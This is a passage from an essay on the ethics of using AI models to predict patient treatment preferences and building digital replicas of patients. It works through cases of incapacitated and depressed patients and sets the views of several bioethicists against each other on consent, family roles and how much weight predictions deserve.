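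The letters are still worth raising with her. Her doctor might say, "You once wrote that you'd never live tied to a machine. What's different now?" Ruth might answer that her brother had nine years of it and she wants to try six months. The doctor would then know that she wants a time limit, which neither the P4 nor her first answer had revealed.

That night Ruth is confused again, pulls at the line and tells the nurse to take it out. The P4's estimate now seems to match her request, but it is based on the old letters and leaves out her decision on Tuesday morning. That decision should prevail over both the estimate and tonight's request. Her distress matters too, because treating a frightened woman by force harms her. If it is safe to stop the session, the nurse can stop it and her doctor can talk to her the next day. Earp and colleagues likewise want doctors to ask patients without capacity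 about their present attitudes, which may deserve weight in their own right.

If this happens every night, the doctor should ask Ruth one morning what the staff ought to do when she pulls at the line. They can then follow her instruction instead of predicting what she would want. If she never becomes clear-headed again, the decision she made on Tuesday remains the best guide until something important happens, such as a stroke or the end of her six months.

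### Whether a model should speak for someone who can't

S will not have a clear-headed morning, so the case for a P4 is much stronger for her than for Ruth. Her relatives may guess wrong, and they may feel guilty for years whichever way they decide. Some patients have no relatives to ask. Earp and colleagues also cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still prioritized their family's involvement once they knew how often relatives misjudge what patients want.

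Funer and Hempeler object that even an accurate prediction is not a choice. They draw on the philosophers Buchanan and Brock's account of advance directives, which are documents setting out a person's wishes in case she loses capacity. Buchanan and Brock held that someone who writes a directive is making a decision, not just leaving evidence about herself. Funer and Hempeler would therefore put at least as much effort into helping people write directives as into prediction. The P4's proposers reply that decades of efforts to promote directives have achieved little, and that directives often have no visible effect on care.

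Ballantyne and Style, in a commentary that the proposers welcome, make a suggestion that could satisfy both sides. The P4 would draft a directive while the person is well, and she would edit and approve it. She would then be present to correct the model while her corrections still mattered. Sim and colleagues' participants often changed their minds to agree with the agent, so she should write down her own answers before she sees the draft.

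Both sides of this argument assume that the patient's own preference should decide the matter. Jecker, Nie and Ho (2026), in *What might Confucius say?*, start from Confucian ethics and consider replicas of people who are newly dead, dying or comatose, mainly as support for the relatives and others who decide for them. They also discuss a predictor for a comatose patient, and recommend caution and more research in different cultures. If a family has a rightful part in the decision, and is not just a source of information about the patient, a replica that announced the answer would be taking over the family's role, though it could still help them talk the decision through.

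A family can have a rightful part in the decision and still misjudge what the patient wants. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* compared 218 patients with their relatives. Prolonging life mattered to 37.2% of the patients and 51.5% of the relatives, while not being a burden mattered to 75.2% of the patients and 58.6% of the relatives. Relatives who wanted to act as the patient would wish would probably want to know about such differences. But if she had wanted them to decide for her, using a prediction of her treatment preference to overrule them would disregard that wish.

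How the model presents its answer may matter as much as whether the hospital uses it. If the model said "Please let me go" to S's parents in her voice, they could hardly hear that as a 70% estimate. Earp and colleagues warn that language models sound equally confident whether or not they have good evidence. A P4 should therefore refer to S as "she", state how uncertain its answer is, and show the messages it relied on. *The Enduring Promise* gives a good example, in which the model cites a dated email from a man called John, who wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in a state like his friend's father's.

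The P4's proposers want it only to support human decisions, and that limit looks right on present evidence. Some of their critics say that a tool for resolving disputes between relatives should be clearly better than the relatives. A model that is right 70.6% of the time does not meet that standard, since relatives are right about two-thirds of the time. S's husband and parents could discuss the model's prediction, but it shouldn't be used to settle any disagreement between them.

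### Diego, whom nobody asked

Unlike S, who cannot answer, and Ruth, who can answer only on some mornings, Diego, an invented patient in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, can answer whenever someone asks him. He is being treated for depression and anxiety at a clinic that has built a replica of him from therapy transcripts, clinicians' notes, sleep data and phone use. He never talks to the replica. Before changing his treatment, the staff use it to simulate his reactions and predict whether a direct message about avoidance would motivate him or make him more ashamed, and whether involving his family would help him keep taking his medication.

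Running the simulation doesn't necessarily wrong Diego. Therapists already imagine how a patient will take a remark, or try it out on a colleague, before talking to the patient. Uber's staff used their "Dara AI" the same way, to prepare for a meeting with the real Khosrowshahi. Some questions are also hard to ask without causing the harm they are meant to prevent. To ask Diego whether a message would shame him, the therapist would have to show it to him.

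The question about Diego's family is different, because he can answer it safely and it is his to decide. The clinic wrongs him if it rings his mother because the replica predicted he would benefit, even if he then takes his tablets more regularly. Kirkpatrick's forged cheque was wrong for the same reason, although it was for the right amount. If Diego has already said that involving his family would be harmful and the staff follow the replica anyway, they wrong him more seriously, because they can't claim they didn't know.

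A patient may not know that his replica exists. If he lets a clinic use his records, he has not obviously agreed to let it simulate his treatment on a model of him. *Cognitive Digital Twins* would require separate permission for collecting the data, building the model, running simulations, acting on them, and passing the results to an insurer. It would also have the clinic record whether a simulation had influenced his treatment and whether he had a chance to dispute it. He should be able to say "this does not represent me" without proving a technical fault.

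The patient's objection will achieve little if his therapist treats it as a symptom. The paper warns that she may come to see his disagreement as something the model predicted, and then nothing he says can count against the model. She could guard against this by writing down, before she speaks to him, which answers would change her mind.

The model's predictions can also come true because the staff believe them. If it predicts that Diego will drop out, they may become more guarded with him, and he may trust them less and leave. The clinic would then record a correct prediction. Even if a prediction doesn't change how the staff behave, it can be right for the wrong reason. The replica might list Diego as poorly motivated because he keeps missing appointments, when he would have told anyone who asked that he has no reliable way of getting there.
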